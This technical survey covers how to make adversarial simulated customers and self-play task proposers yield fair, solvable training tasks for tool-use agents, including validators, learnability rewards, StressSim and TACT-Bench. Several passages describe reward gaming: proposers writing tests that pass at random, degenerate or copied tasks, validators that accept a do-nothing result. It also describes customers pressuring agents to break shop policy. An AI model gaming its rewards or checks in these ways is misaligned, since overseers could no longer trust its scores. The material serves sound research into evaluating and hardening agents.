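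A person can often tell why a conversation failed, which a success count doesn't show. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks checked by people, as evidence that curated tasks can be unreliable without extensive human inspection. People are too slow to test every user an adversary proposes, but they could review a sample of the rejected ones.

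An agent with privileged access, such as one that can read the hidden goal, shows whether the tools can reach a state that the validator accepts. *CuES* (Mai, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses a related check, in which an agent explores an environment, and the system turns its recorded actions into goals and admits each goal only after carrying it out again. But a reference agent that knows the hidden goal has the same flaw as a hint that names Yusuf's keyboard, because it makes the task look solvable even when Yusuf stays silent.

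### Successes that prove nothing

A reference agent can also satisfy the validator by breaching policy, for example by making an exchange that Yusuf never confirmed, which wouldn't show that the task is solvable. As with hinted conversations, the developer has to check successful rollouts for such breaches.

The reference agent may also have information the learner can't get. τ-bench has been public since 2024, so a recent model may have memorised that Yusuf takes the keyboard with no backlight. To test for this, the developer can change Yusuf's preference to the white backlight, update the validator to match, and run the reference agent again.

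Guessing is harder to exclude. A higher m may seem to solve the problem, but it can remove the wrong users. With 16 attempts, the chances of admission are:

| User | Reference's success rate | m = 1 | m = 4 | m = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, moderately hard | 0.80 | over 99% | over 99% | 80% |
| Fair, very hard | 0.20 | 97% | 40% | under 1% |
| Never says which of two items he wants | 0.50 | over 99% | 99% | 4% |
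| Never says which of ten items he wants | 0.10 | 81% | 7% | under 1% |

Requiring four successes excludes most customers who hide one choice among ten but almost none who hide one choice of two, and it also rejects more than half of the very hard but fair customers. Requiring 12 excludes the customers whose choice the reference agent can only guess, but also every very hard customer. A developer has to check how the reference agent succeeded, especially whether it learned the customer's choice before acting on it.

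### The learner as its own reference

Using the learner as the reference agent takes the least extra compute, since training already requires its rollouts. If some rollouts succeed and others fail, the simulated user can be satisfied and the learner has room to improve. *No Regrets* (2024) applied this idea to game levels and other goal-directed tasks. It scores a level by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate on that level. The score is 0.25 when the learner succeeds half the time, 0.16 when it succeeds one time in five, and 0 when it always fails or always succeeds.

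The formula comes from work on curricula by Tzannetos and colleagues. For two simple learning settings, they showed that choosing the task with the highest learnability at each step maximises the expected immediate improvement. Learnability is also the variance of a reward that is either 1 or 0. This suits GRPO, which learns only from differences between rewards in a group.

Several recent systems use the learner's success rate to reward a proposer, a model that writes training tasks for the learner. The proposer has the adversary's role, though it writes problems instead of playing customers. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both writes and solves coding tasks, and *More* (2026) rewards its proposer in a similar way after eight attempts at each task. Wei and colleagues train a model to plant bugs in real software and then repair them. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, have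 one model write mathematics questions for another, and Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, do the same with theorems. If s is the observed success rate, the rewards are:

| System | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | 1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1 |
| *More* | 1 − s, if the task is valid and s is above 0 |
| Wei and colleagues | 1 − 1.8s, if s is between 0 and 1; −0.8 if s is 0 or 1; −1 if the task is invalid |
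| Huang and colleagues | 1 at s = 0.5, falling steadily to 0 at s = 0 and s = 1, minus a penalty for repetition |
| Bailey and colleagues | (1 − s) × a quality score, if s is above 0 and not among the top 30% of the batch |

Four of the five formulas seem to favour tasks that the learner almost never solves. But a success rate measured from a few attempts is noisy, and this shifts the proposer's best choice towards the middle. With eight attempts, a task that the learner solves 5% of the time has a 66% chance of producing no success at all, which costs Wei and colleagues' proposer 0.8. Its expected reward for a valid task with true success rate p is

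1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

which is highest when p is about 0.26. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2.

### A fair user or a coin toss

A middling success rate doesn't show that the learner has anything to learn. Suppose one version of Yusuf mentions the thermostat only if the agent asks whether he wants to exchange anything else, and the learner forgets to ask in half of its rollouts. Another version names both items at once, then either confirms the exchange or hangs up at random.

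| | Fair but hard | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Learnability | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| An ideal agent's success rate | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Learner's success rate after training | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Learnability after training | 0 | 0.25 |

The two users look the same at first. Once the learner has mastered the fair user, an adversary rewarded for learnability will prefer the coin-toss user and can keep using it indefinitely. The coin-toss user's rewards don't depend on what the learner does, so the learner gets only noise from them. Regret against an ideal agent would be 0 for the coin-toss user from the beginning.

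Fixing the user's random choices in advance can separate the two. If a developer draws four random seeds and runs the learner four times with each, the coin-toss Yusuf will hang up in all four rollouts for some seeds and in none for others. With the fair Yusuf, results will usually vary within a seed, because the variation comes from the learner. Calculating learnability separately for each seed gives 0 for the coin-toss Yusuf and 0.25 for the fair one. This test doesn't catch the Yusuf who never says which keyboard he wants, because his results depend on whether the learner guesses correctly.

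A capable adversary could also evade the solvability test. Wei and colleagues describe a proposer that writes a software test which passes at random, with whatever probability earns the most reward. Requiring consistent results doesn't prevent this, because the proposer can base the outcome on an arbitrary calculation on the submitted code's text. The same code then always gets the same result, but the solver still can't predict it. A simulated user could similarly hang up whenever the agent's first message has an odd number of letters. This strategy is theoretical. Wei and colleagues did not report seeing it in training, and they doubt that a proposer unaware of its situation would find it.

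### What proposers learn to write

In practice, proposers have tended to drift in simpler ways. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists curriculum collapse and faulty environments among the main risks of letting models generate their own training.

*R-Zero* shows how a success-rate band can admit tasks with wrong answers. The solver answers each question ten times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. It keeps the question if three to seven of the ten answers match that one. Huang and colleagues compared the majority answers with GPT-4o's, which they took as the truth. Agreement fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third, so more than a third of the training answers in the third round were probably wrong.

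The band still helped, as the 4-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 31.15 to 26.69 on general reasoning and from 49.07 to 47.35 on mathematics when Huang and colleagues removed it. They suggest that questions with very little agreement are often ambiguous or badly posed. But even with the band, the same model's mathematics score dropped to 46.52 after a fourth round. A customer-service system would face a similar risk if its validator relied on agents agreeing with each other. Checking the database against a fixed correct state avoids this risk.

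A reliable validator doesn't stop every kind of drift. Bailey and colleagues trained their proposer to write theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. They gave it real theorems that the solver had not yet proved and asked for simpler, related ones. A third model, the Guide, scored each new theorem on how relevant it was to the real one and how cleanly it was stated.

Without the Guide, nearly all the proposer's theorems came to have conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the real theorems. The conclusions also grew to almost ten times the usual length. With the Guide, both this share and the length of conclusions stayed close to those of the real theorems. The proposer produced more solvable theorems without the Guide, but the solver learned less from them.

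The Guide had a modest effect on final performance. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the real theorems with it and 65.5% without it, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. When they removed the Guide and also took the real theorems out of the proposer's instructions, the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Basing new tasks on real ones therefore seems to have mattered more than scoring their quality. Freezing the proposer was also worse than training it, because the solver soon mastered everything the frozen proposer wrote.

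Other results suggest that success rates are a weak guide for a proposer. Wei and colleagues found that their full reward had a negligible advantage over one that depended only on whether a bug passed the validity checks. They suspect that a single noisy number gives the proposer too little information about what makes a bug hard. The proposer's instructions did matter. When asked only for bugs, it made trivial one-line changes, but asking it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes gave better training.

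*CompassPlay* (2026) trained a coding model with *Absolute Zero*'s reward and compared it with a model whose proposer received no reward. The model trained with the reward scored higher on coding (56.9 against 55.0) but slightly lower on mathematics (47.7 against 48.0). However, the model without the reward had only one training run. *CompassPlay*'s own method estimates whether training on a task would improve the model on a set of reference problems. It scored 1.5 points higher than *Absolute Zero*'s reward on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics.

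This reward could also be exploited. In a theorem-proving experiment, the proposer could see its reference theorem, and by iteration 75, 96% of its eligible theorems were near copies of the reference. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

Proposers can also learn to satisfy a filter. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a proposer explores software and then writes tasks. A rule-based filter requires a task description, a list of distinct subtasks, and evidence that the proposer encountered the applications and objects it mentions. The share of tasks that passed rose from about 45% to about 80% during training. A higher pass rate is useful when the rules describe a sound task, but these rules don't test whether an agent can complete the task. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses both kinds of check. It first verifies each problem, then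 drops those that the learner solves in none or all of eight attempts.

None of these proposers played a customer, but a simulated user could drift as the theorems did. For example, it could give Yusuf a dozen nested fallbacks that an agent could satisfy but no real customer would have, and he would still pass the reference agent's test. Li and colleagues found that methods for checking whether an environment works correctly are well established, but that methods for checking whether it resembles reality have received too little study. The closest equivalent of Bailey and colleagues' remedy would be to base each simulated user on a real customer's request and score the result against that request.

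## Hidden goals with a verified solution

A reference agent tests an existing simulated user, but developers can also apply a constraint before the user says anything. They fix the hidden goal, store a sequence of tool calls that achieves it, run the calls and confirm that the validator accepts the result. The adversary may then change how the user talks, but not the hidden goal.

For a task (g, s₀, V), let a* be the stored sequence and Exec(a*, s₀) the state it produces. The task passes if

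V(s₀) = 0 and V(Exec(a*, s₀)) = 1

The condition on s₀ removes tasks that are complete before the agent acts. The other condition shows that the tools can reach a state the validator accepts. For Yusuf Rossi, a* is a single exchange call with his order number, the keyboard and thermostat he is returning, their replacements and a payment method. The shop's tools are deterministic functions, so running the call once settles whether it works, whereas 16 failures by a reference agent would not prove that the task is unsolvable.

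*Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) creates variants of a task by rewriting the user's request, changing the set of tools or burying a tool's output in long system logs. Many of these variants keep the same correct tool call and final answer, so one stored answer can score them all.

### Where the stored solution comes from

Each task in τ-bench is handmade and pairs the customer's instruction with the correct write actions, the tool calls that change the database. Yao and colleagues drafted an instruction, let GPT-4 Turbo attempt the task, and reworded the instruction wherever the attempt exposed an ambiguity. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and examined every task with a zero or low success rate. They could also copy an agent's actions from a trial and correct them, which was easier than writing the solution from scratch.

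Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), uses a program to build tasks. It simulates a phone company's technical support and divides it into small problems, each with functions that create a fault, fix it and check the result. One function might switch on airplane mode, another switch it off, and a third check that the phone has service. The program combined problems from 15 groups into 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. For every combination, the program confirms that the checks pass after the whole solution has run and that the task stays unsolved until then.

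Language models now write such tasks in bulk. *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a graph that links two τ-bench tools when the output of one can feed the input of the other. A random walk through the graph suggests a plausible series of calls, and a language model turns it into an instruction, a list of correct actions and the answers the customer should receive. The system runs the actions, checks them against the shop's policy and asks a committee of language models whether they fit the instruction. It sends failed tasks back for revision with an explanation.

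Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, start with the instruction instead. A language model writes it, then a validator, then a database with everything the task needs plus some distracting records. Finally, the model writes a program that solves the task, and the system applies the two conditions above. The researchers generated 458,752 tasks this way.

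Other pipelines differ mainly in which part they create first. In *CompoWorld* (2026), a coding agent must solve the task in the environment before finalising the instruction. *ClawForge* (2026) fills in a template that produces the instruction, starting state, solution and validators together. *Agent World Model* (2026) first lists ten tasks for a scenario, then designs a database to make them all feasible. The tasks are therefore likely to be workable, but the design can contain mistakes that only running a solution would reveal.

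### What each check removes

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, measured how much these checks matter. In their method, a model first acts as challenger, exploring an environment through its tools and then writing a task. The same model later trains on the tasks that survive. Each task has four parts:

- an instruction;
- a verification function, which plays the validator's role;
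- an example solution;
- at least three failure cases, which are near misses that the function should reject.

In the example given to the challenger, a customer wants to exchange a water bottle for a glass one. One failure case picks the wrong replacement, and another does the same and charges the wrong card. If any check fails, the challenger receives the error message and can revise the task.

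With Llama-3.1-8B as challenger, few tasks survived:

| Parts of the task | What the filter requires | Tasks that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and verification function | The function runs | 47.7% |
| The same, plus an example solution | The function accepts the solution | 9.5% |
| The same, plus failure cases | It also rejects every failure case | 5.2% |

One of the researchers then read 50 attempts at the surviving shop tasks for each version. Requiring a working solution removed many impossible tasks, such as returning an order that doesn't exist. But it also increased the number of attempts that earned a reward without doing what the customer asked, because many surviving functions were too lenient, and some accepted an unchanged database.

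This is a selection effect, because a function that accepts everything passes the solution check with any example solution, while a strict function passes only with a correct one. Going by the pass rates, the check kept about one in five of the tasks whose function ran. If the same pool of tasks had gone through both filters, functions that accept everything would have become about five times as common among the remaining tasks. Adding the failure cases removed all of these false successes from the sample.

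Many attempts still failed through no fault of the agent, mostly because the instruction left out something the agent needed. For example, "Help me return one of my latest orders" doesn't say which order, though the example solution names one. The automatic checks don't use the instruction, so they can't detect missing information. Zhou and colleagues also deleted order numbers from the shop instructions after generation, so that the agent would have to look them up in the customer's account. If such an edit removed the only clue to the right order, the example solution would still run.

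Training on the filtered tasks raised the model's average success rate from 12.0% to 23.5% across four environments. Most of the gain came from web browsing and calculation, while success rose from 8.9% to 13.0% in the τ-bench shop and from 2.5% to 4.2% in the airline. An earlier method, in which the model proposed tasks without exploring and judged its own success, averaged 12.9%. The two methods differ in more than their filters, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the checks contributed. One drawback of filtering was that it left the small model's tasks more alike in length, which didn't happen when a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the tasks.

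### SPADE's checks for tool-use tasks

SPADE, the system that estimates regret from hints, includes a solution with each tool-use environment, but only as a description in words. Liu and colleagues list no check that executes it. The designer is instructed to trace the solution mentally and confirm that each success criterion changes from false to true at the right step.

After a basic test of whether the program runs, the environment goes through two automatic checks. The first resets the environment with several random seeds, evaluates every criterion on the starting state, and rejects the environment if a criterion causes an error under every seed. The second asks a language model whether each criterion can be met with some tool, whether any criterion is already met at the start, and whether the agent could work out the values it needs.

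The reset check catches crashes, but a criterion can run without crashing and still be impossible to meet. Liu and colleagues warn the designer about one such case, in which the order history is a list of records and the criterion searches it for the bare word "laptop". The result is always false, so the task can never finish. Another example is a refund tool that looks up a refund number that no other tool stores. Running a stored solution would expose both faults at once, whereas SPADE relies on the language model to detect them.

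The language model assesses whether the agent could learn the values it needs, which running a solution doesn't test. A developer could use both, running the solution to establish what the tools can do and using the language model to compare the solution with what the agent will be told.

### What an executed solution proves

An accepted run proves that the tools can reach a state the validator accepts, and that an agent which already knows the goal could get there. Szot and colleagues state that their solver has this advantage. It reads the whole database, including identifiers that the agent has to find through the tools. Their instructions state the goal unambiguously and require no conversation with a user, so the agent at least knows what to look for. With a simulated customer, the agent is no longer guaranteed to know this, because it learns only what the customer tells it.

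The gap shows in the order of the quantifiers. Write V_g for the validator that belongs to goal g. Execution establishes that

for every goal g, there is a sequence a with V_g(Exec(a, s₀)) = 1

whereas solvability requires that

there is one agent that succeeds for every goal g it cannot tell apart

In the version where Yusuf never says which of two keyboards he wants, each choice has its own stored exchange call, and the two calls differ only in one item number. Both calls pass verification, but the agent still has to guess which keyboard he wants, so no agent can solve the task reliably.

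The table returns to the six kinds of unfair user from the beginning and asks whether an executed solution rules them out.

| What the user does | Ruled out? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never gives a needed fact | No | The stored call already contains the fact |
| Contradicts itself | Partly | Execution exposes a contradiction in the written goal, but not one made up while talking |
| Changes the goal | No | The written goal stays fixed, but the user can still depart from it |
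| Asks for something no tool can do | Yes | No sequence of calls would satisfy the validator |
| Refuses to confirm | No | The exchange tool runs without a yes |
| Ends the conversation early | No | The stored solution involves no conversation |

With only this constraint, an adversary can still make the task impossible in most of the ways it could before. A developer also has to control what the user says, for instance by checking information coverage.

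Technical support makes the gap wider, because the user may have to carry out part of the solution. In τ²-bench, only the customer can switch off airplane mode on their phone. The program verifies this step by calling the function directly, but a simulated customer could refuse to do it. Barres and colleagues also tested agents that controlled the customer's tools themselves. When the agents had to guide a customer instead, their success rate fell by around 20%. These customers were meant to cooperate, so the drop suggests how much difficulty conversation adds even without an adversary.

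Prabhakar and colleagues partly close the gap. After verifying a task, they simulate a conversation about it between a customer and an agent, and keep the conversation only if the final database and the agent's answers are correct. Each success is some evidence that the customer disclosed enough, though the agent could also have guessed correctly. This evidence applies to the customer behaviour that was tested, so if an adversary later rewrites that behaviour, the task must be tested again.

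### Validators that are wrong

A validator can accept its stored solution and still be wrong. Suppose a language model misreads Yusuf's instruction and puts the white keyboard in both the solution and the validator. The solution passes and the task is accepted, but every agent that gives Yusuf what he asked for fails. In Szot and colleagues' pipeline, the model is given the validator when it writes the solver, so the solver can satisfy a mistaken rule as easily as a correct one. Prabhakar and colleagues' committee checks for this kind of mismatch by comparing the instruction with the actions, but its majority vote is a judgement and doesn't prove that they match.

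Overly lenient validators are easier to test for. A validator that checks only Yusuf's keyboard would reject the starting state and accept his full exchange, so it would meet both conditions for admission. The τ²-bench rule that the task must stay unsolved until the last step wouldn't catch this either, because his solution is a single call. A failure case that exchanges the keyboard but not the thermostat would expose the fault. However, failure cases catch only the mistakes their writer thought of, and the writer is often the model that made the mistake.

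### Goals with several acceptable outcomes

One executed solution shows that one outcome is acceptable, but not whether others are. If Yusuf would be happy with either keyboard but the validator accepts only one, a competent agent will sometimes fail for a choice he approved.

Yao and colleagues deal with this by writing instructions that allow only one outcome. In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair from the same order. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so her instruction says she prefers whichever saves her more money. It also tells her to ask how much each option would save, and the validator checks that the agent told her both amounts.

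Small omissions can undo this work. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a customer with no stated payment preference may name one card in one conversation and a different card in the next. The final databases then differ, even though the agent followed the customer's instructions both times. An adversary rewarded for failures could learn to name whichever card fails validation while still looking like a cooperative customer.

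Another remedy is to loosen the validator. Some tests compare an agent's tool calls with the reference calls, which penalises a different sequence that achieves the same result. *StateForge* (2026) avoids this by running the reference solution and storing only the difference between the starting and final states. *EnvFactory* (2026) generates several candidate solutions, selects the best and marks the arguments whose values don't affect correctness. The assertions in τ²-bench are looser still, since they check only whether the phone works. Each of these changes could make the validator accept wrong solutions, so a developer who loosens it should run the failure cases again.

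### Policies that forbid the stored solution

Running a solution shows that the tools permit it, but the tools may permit actions that the policy forbids. τ-bench builds some of its rules into its tools. For example, the shop's software rejects a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules exist only in the written policy. The airline's free baggage allowance depends on membership and cabin class, but the agent enters the number of bags to charge for, so a stored solution that charged for too few would run without an error.

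If the stored solution breaks the policy and the validator accepts nothing else, an obedient agent fails every time, and training rewards only disobedience.

Prabhakar and colleagues translate the policies into small test programs and run them on the record of stored actions. These tests can catch an exchange on an undelivered order, but they can't check whether the customer said yes, because no conversation has taken place yet. Barres and colleagues reduce the chance of a conflict by reversing the order of work. They generate the agent's policy from the tasks and their solutions, then refine all the materials together by hand.

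### When the right answer is no

Some customers want something the policy forbids. The task can still be fair, because the agent can refuse. For such a user, "solvable" means that a correct, safe outcome exists and that an agent could reach it with the information available.

The usual filter excludes tasks in which the agent should only refuse. The correct final database in such a task is the starting one, so V(s₀) = 1 and the task fails the first condition. Zhou and colleagues found that 40% of τ-bench's airline tasks counted as successes when the agent took no action, and they removed these tasks to reduce noise. This sensibly avoids rewarding idleness, but it would also remove any task that tests only whether the agent refuses.

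SPADE avoids this problem by requiring its designer to supply a tool for declining whenever it includes a request that no tool can meet. The tool records that the agent declined, so a correct refusal changes the state and doing nothing no longer passes. In other cases, the agent should refuse and then help in another way. For example, one τ-bench passenger wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids, so the agent should propose cancelling and rebooking.

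Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACT-Bench*, give refusal tasks a full format. The benchmark simulates a shop whose customers try to persuade the agent to break its policy, so they are closer to malicious than Yusuf is. Besides the user, the type of task and the user's instruction, each task specifies:

- the safe actions, A*, which lead to the correct outcome;
- the forbidden tools, F;
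- one or more matched legitimate tasks, B, which ask for something similar that the policy allows.

Running A* from the starting database gives the safe target state. The agent handles the task safely if it never calls a tool in F and the final database matches that state. A language model checks that free-text fields, such as the reason on a support ticket, have the same meaning. Everything else must match exactly. In one task, a customer wants a refund put on a new gift card and sent to an outside email address without the required approval. In the legitimate version, the customer asks for the refund to go on a gift card already in the account.

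Two of the benchmark's requirements keep these tasks fair. The policy given to the agent always explicitly forbids what the customer wants, so the agent never has to guess. And where A* includes a permitted alternative, the customer eventually stops pressing, asks for that alternative and cooperates. Otherwise, a customer who never accepted the alternative could make the safe target unreachable even for an agent that had refused correctly.

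The matched tasks catch agents that refuse too much. Hashemi Rad and colleagues combine both abilities in one score:

PST = (1/|S|) Σ rₛcₛ

Here S is the set of adversarial tasks, rₛ is 1 if the agent handled task s safely and explicitly refused the forbidden request, and cₛ is the agent's success rate on the matched legitimate tasks. An agent scores 0 if it refuses every request or grants every request.

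Two safeguards that vet an agent's proposed database changes ranked differently on failure rate and on the combined score. Averaged over six agents, a language model checker lowered the failure rate by 9.41 points, and rules written in code lowered it by 8.35. But the coded rules raised the combined score by 8.56 points, while the language model raised it by only 2.03.

Pairing can also bring back the problem of the silent customer. If a forbidden request and its legitimate counterpart differ only in a fact that the agent can't discover, no agent can handle both correctly, even though each has a verified safe outcome. The gift-card pair avoids this problem because the agent can see from the request and the customer's account where the money would go.

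## Holding the user to its goal during the conversation

A stored solution proves that the shop's tools can make Yusuf Rossi's exchange, but the agent still can't complete it if Yusuf loses interest in the keyboard halfway through or never mentions the thermostat. A developer can address this by building rules into the simulated user, lowering the adversary's score for invalid conversations, or discarding those conversations afterwards. StressSim, Sharma and colleagues' adversarial user, combines all three methods.

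### The parts of the StressSim user

StressSim divides the user's work among three modules, all of them calls to GPT-5.4 nano in the experiments.

The first keeps a goal ledger. It breaks the hidden goal into sub-goals, which for Yusuf would be exchanging the keyboard and exchanging the thermostat. As the conversation proceeds, it marks each sub-goal as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or user error.

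The second is the planner, which reads the ledger, the conversation so far and an instruction describing difficult tactics. It then decides what the user should reveal or ask next and in what tone, whether the user should make a deliberate mistake, and whether to end the conversation.

The third is a generator that puts the plan into words. It receives only the plan, so it can't reveal a fact that the planner has left out.

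The adversary controls only the planner's instruction. The software supplies the hidden goal separately, and the instruction can't contain concrete facts from that goal. So the adversary can't swap Yusuf's keyboard for headphones, but it could still tell the planner never to offer a second choice. The ledger records progress but doesn't enforce it, so StressSim also needs to test the finished conversation.

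### What counts as a valid conversation

Part of that test is information coverage, which means that the user stated or confirmed every fact the agent needed. For a goal g, let I(g) be the set of those facts. In a rollout τ, cov(i, τ) is 1 if the user conveyed fact i, and

C_info(τ, g) = 1 only if cov(i, τ) = 1 for every i in I(g)

A fact that the agent brings up counts only if the user explicitly accepts it. Yusuf's facts would include his name and postcode, the two items, the versions he wants and his fallback. If he never says which keyboard he would accept, coverage fails.

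Coverage, however, does not depend on when the user conveys each fact. If Yusuf describes the thermostat only after the keyboard exchange has closed the order, he has still conveyed every fact. One of the failures printed by Sharma and colleagues shows how much timing can matter. A customer booked a restaurant for Sunday and then, without having mentioned a train, asked about a time "after 16:45 on Monday". GPT-5.4 nano took this as a change to the booking and moved the meal to Monday. The customer gave the train's route in the next message. The agent was at fault, because it should have asked before cancelling a valid booking, but the late explanation would have counted towards coverage even if the customer had refused to answer earlier questions.

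A language model judges coverage, and a second call judges the user's behaviour on five points:

| Judgement | The user fails if it |
|---|---|
| Natural | sounds like a tester and not like a plausible customer |
| Self-consistent | contradicts what it said it wanted |
| Progressive | keeps blocking the task after reasonable clarification |
| Non-repetitive | repeats a request, correction or complaint excessively |
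| Goal-seeking | stops genuinely trying to achieve its goal |

A conversation is valid only if coverage is complete and the user passes all five judgements. Together with a verified solution, these tests address every kind of unfair user described at the beginning. For example, a customer who never says yes should fail the progressive judgement.

### The score and the search

StressSim gives each rollout the score

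R = −(1/m) Σⱼ Sⱼ − β(1 − C)

where m is the number of sub-tasks, Sⱼ is 1 if the agent completed sub-task j, and C is 1 if the conversation was valid. The penalty β is 5. With Yusuf's two exchanges as the sub-tasks, the scores are:

| Rollout | Sub-tasks completed | Valid? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exchanges only the keyboard | 1 of 2 | Yes | −0.5 − 0 = −0.5 |
| The agent exchanges both items | 2 of 2 | Yes | −1 − 0 = −1 |
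| Yusuf never gives his fallback, and the agent exchanges nothing | 0 of 2 | No | 0 − 5 = −5 |

The adversary receives a higher reward for a valid conversation in which the agent succeeds completely than for an invalid one in which the agent fails completely, so it gains nothing from simulating an impossible user if the judge recognises that user as impossible.

The adversary searches for a good instruction separately for each task and agent:

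1. A language model writes several variations on a starting instruction.
2. StressSim tries each one in a conversation with the agent and scores the result.
3. The language model rewrites the best valid instructions, using the scores, the sub-goals the agent failed, any validity failures and excerpts from the conversation.
4. StressSim tries the rewritten instructions and keeps the best of the old and new ones.

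Steps 3 and 4 repeat for four iterations, with 20 rollouts per task in total. The best instruction then controls the user in the test.

The stated objective is the average score over many conversations, which allows some unfairness. Suppose one instruction always produces valid conversations in which the agent completes half the task, for an average of −0.5. Another makes the agent fail completely every time but produces an invalid conversation 8% of the time. Its average is −0.4, so it ranks above the first.

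The printed algorithm, however, scores each instruction on a single rollout, so any β above 1 gives the same ranking, with every valid rollout above every invalid one. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless report that on MultiWOZ, a set of travel-booking tasks, raising β from 2 to 10 increased the share of conversations that were valid at the first attempt from 0.90 to 0.98 and made the users slightly easier. This may be noise, or it may arise because the model that rewrites the instructions receives the scores.

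### How much harder the users became

Sharma and colleagues tested three agents on 50 tasks each from MultiWOZ and the shop and airline in τ-bench. They collected five valid conversations per task, discarding invalid ones and retrying up to 15 times. They report two measures for each task, based on the number of successes c among the five:

pass@4 = 1 − C(5 − c, 4) / C(5, 4)

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(5, 4)

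C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Pass@4 estimates the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, and pass^4 estimates the chance that all four do. An agent that succeeds in three of five attempts has a pass@4 of 1 and a pass^4 of 0.

The table compares the ordinary user with StressSim. First-attempt validity is the share of conversations that passed the validity test without a retry.

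| Tasks | Agent | pass^4 | pass@4 | First-attempt validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | GPT-5.4 nano | 0.532 → 0.168 | 0.956 → 0.980 | 0.92 → 0.96 |
| MultiWOZ | Kimi K2.6 | 0.820 → 0.384 | 0.980 → 0.980 | 0.94 → 0.94 |
| MultiWOZ | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.916 → 0.620 | 0.944 → 0.980 | 0.92 → 1.00 |
| Shop | GPT-5.4 nano | 0.076 → 0.000 | 0.556 → 0.436 | 0.86 → 0.90 |
| Shop | Kimi K2.6 | 0.320 → 0.000 | 0.840 → 0.592 | 0.90 → 0.92 |
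| Shop | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.320 → 0.100 | 0.788 → 0.668 | 0.96 → 1.00 |
| Airline | GPT-5.4 nano | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.252 → 0.204 | 0.98 → 0.94 |
| Airline | Kimi K2.6 | 0.200 → 0.072 | 0.552 → 0.680 | 0.92 → 0.94 |
| Airline | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.244 → 0.076 | 0.568 → 0.512 | 1.00 → 0.92 |

StressSim lowered pass^4 wherever it had been above zero. The agents mostly became less reliable rather than incapable. In the shop, for instance, Kimi's pass^4 fell to zero, but it still succeeded in 27.2% of conversations, down from 55.2%.

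Sharma and colleagues also ran four of the difficult users that Shim and colleagues wrote by hand. In the shop, all three agents had a lower pass^4 with StressSim than with any of these users. On MultiWOZ, the user who asks for unavailable services was harder than StressSim, with pass^4 values of 0.044, 0.208 and 0.160 for the three agents.

Sharma and colleagues say that this user was worse at preserving the goal, since its first-attempt validity was only 0.80 and 0.84 with two of the agents. But its first-attempt validity was 0.98 with Gemini, and the scores exclude invalid conversations. Evidently, a well-chosen handwritten tactic can beat a short search.

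### Could another agent have served these users?

On MultiWOZ, pass@4 was 0.98 with every agent, so each agent completed at least 49 of the 50 tasks at least once. Some successes may have been lucky, but this result would be unlikely if many of the simulated users were impossible to satisfy.

The shop results are less reassuring, because Kimi's pass@4 fell from 0.840 to 0.592. Judging from the published averages, Kimi failed every attempt at five to eight tasks with the ordinary user and at 18 to 20 with StressSim. The StressSim users may have been difficult but possible to serve, or the judge may have passed users whom no agent could serve. Five failed attempts per task are too few to tell which, and Sharma and colleagues did not run a reference agent on the unsolved tasks.

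The airline results are even harder to interpret. Kimi's pass@4 rose by 0.128 with the adversarial user, which suggests that chance can shift this measure considerably. The tasks may also be faulty. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page on the original airline test, 24 of its 50 tasks have known problems, such as wrong answers or contradictory policies. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since made many corrections to the airline and shop tasks. If Sharma and colleagues used the original airline tasks, some would have been unsolvable no matter which user was simulated.

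Another of their experiments, run to see whether tactics transfer between agents, gives a better clue. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol with users following the instructions that the search had found against Gemini in the shop. Sol's scores barely changed from those with the ordinary user. Its pass@4 went from 0.704 to 0.696, and its pass^4 went from 0.296 to 0.304. Users who were impossible for every agent would have lowered Sol's scores too. A search against Sol itself did lower its pass^4, to 0.112, so Sol had weaknesses of its own.

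This works as an informal reference-agent test, and it suggests that most of the users found against Gemini were solvable. The averages could still hide a few impossible ones. The experiment also did not include the users found against Kimi.

When Sharma and colleagues doubled the search budget from 20 to 40 rollouts per task against Gemini in the shop, pass^4 stayed at 0.100 but pass@4 fell from 0.668 to 0.568. First-attempt validity remained at 1.00. The longer search may have found fair users who were even harder, or unfair behaviour that the judge didn't recognise.

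### How well the judge agrees with people

Two people checked the judge on 100 conversations, about half of which it had marked invalid. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Judgement | Judge and first annotator | Judge and second annotator | The two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.729 | 0.968 | 0.768 |
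| Self-consistent | 0.852 | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Progressive | 0.919 | 0.948 | 0.921 |
| Non-repetitive | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.908 |
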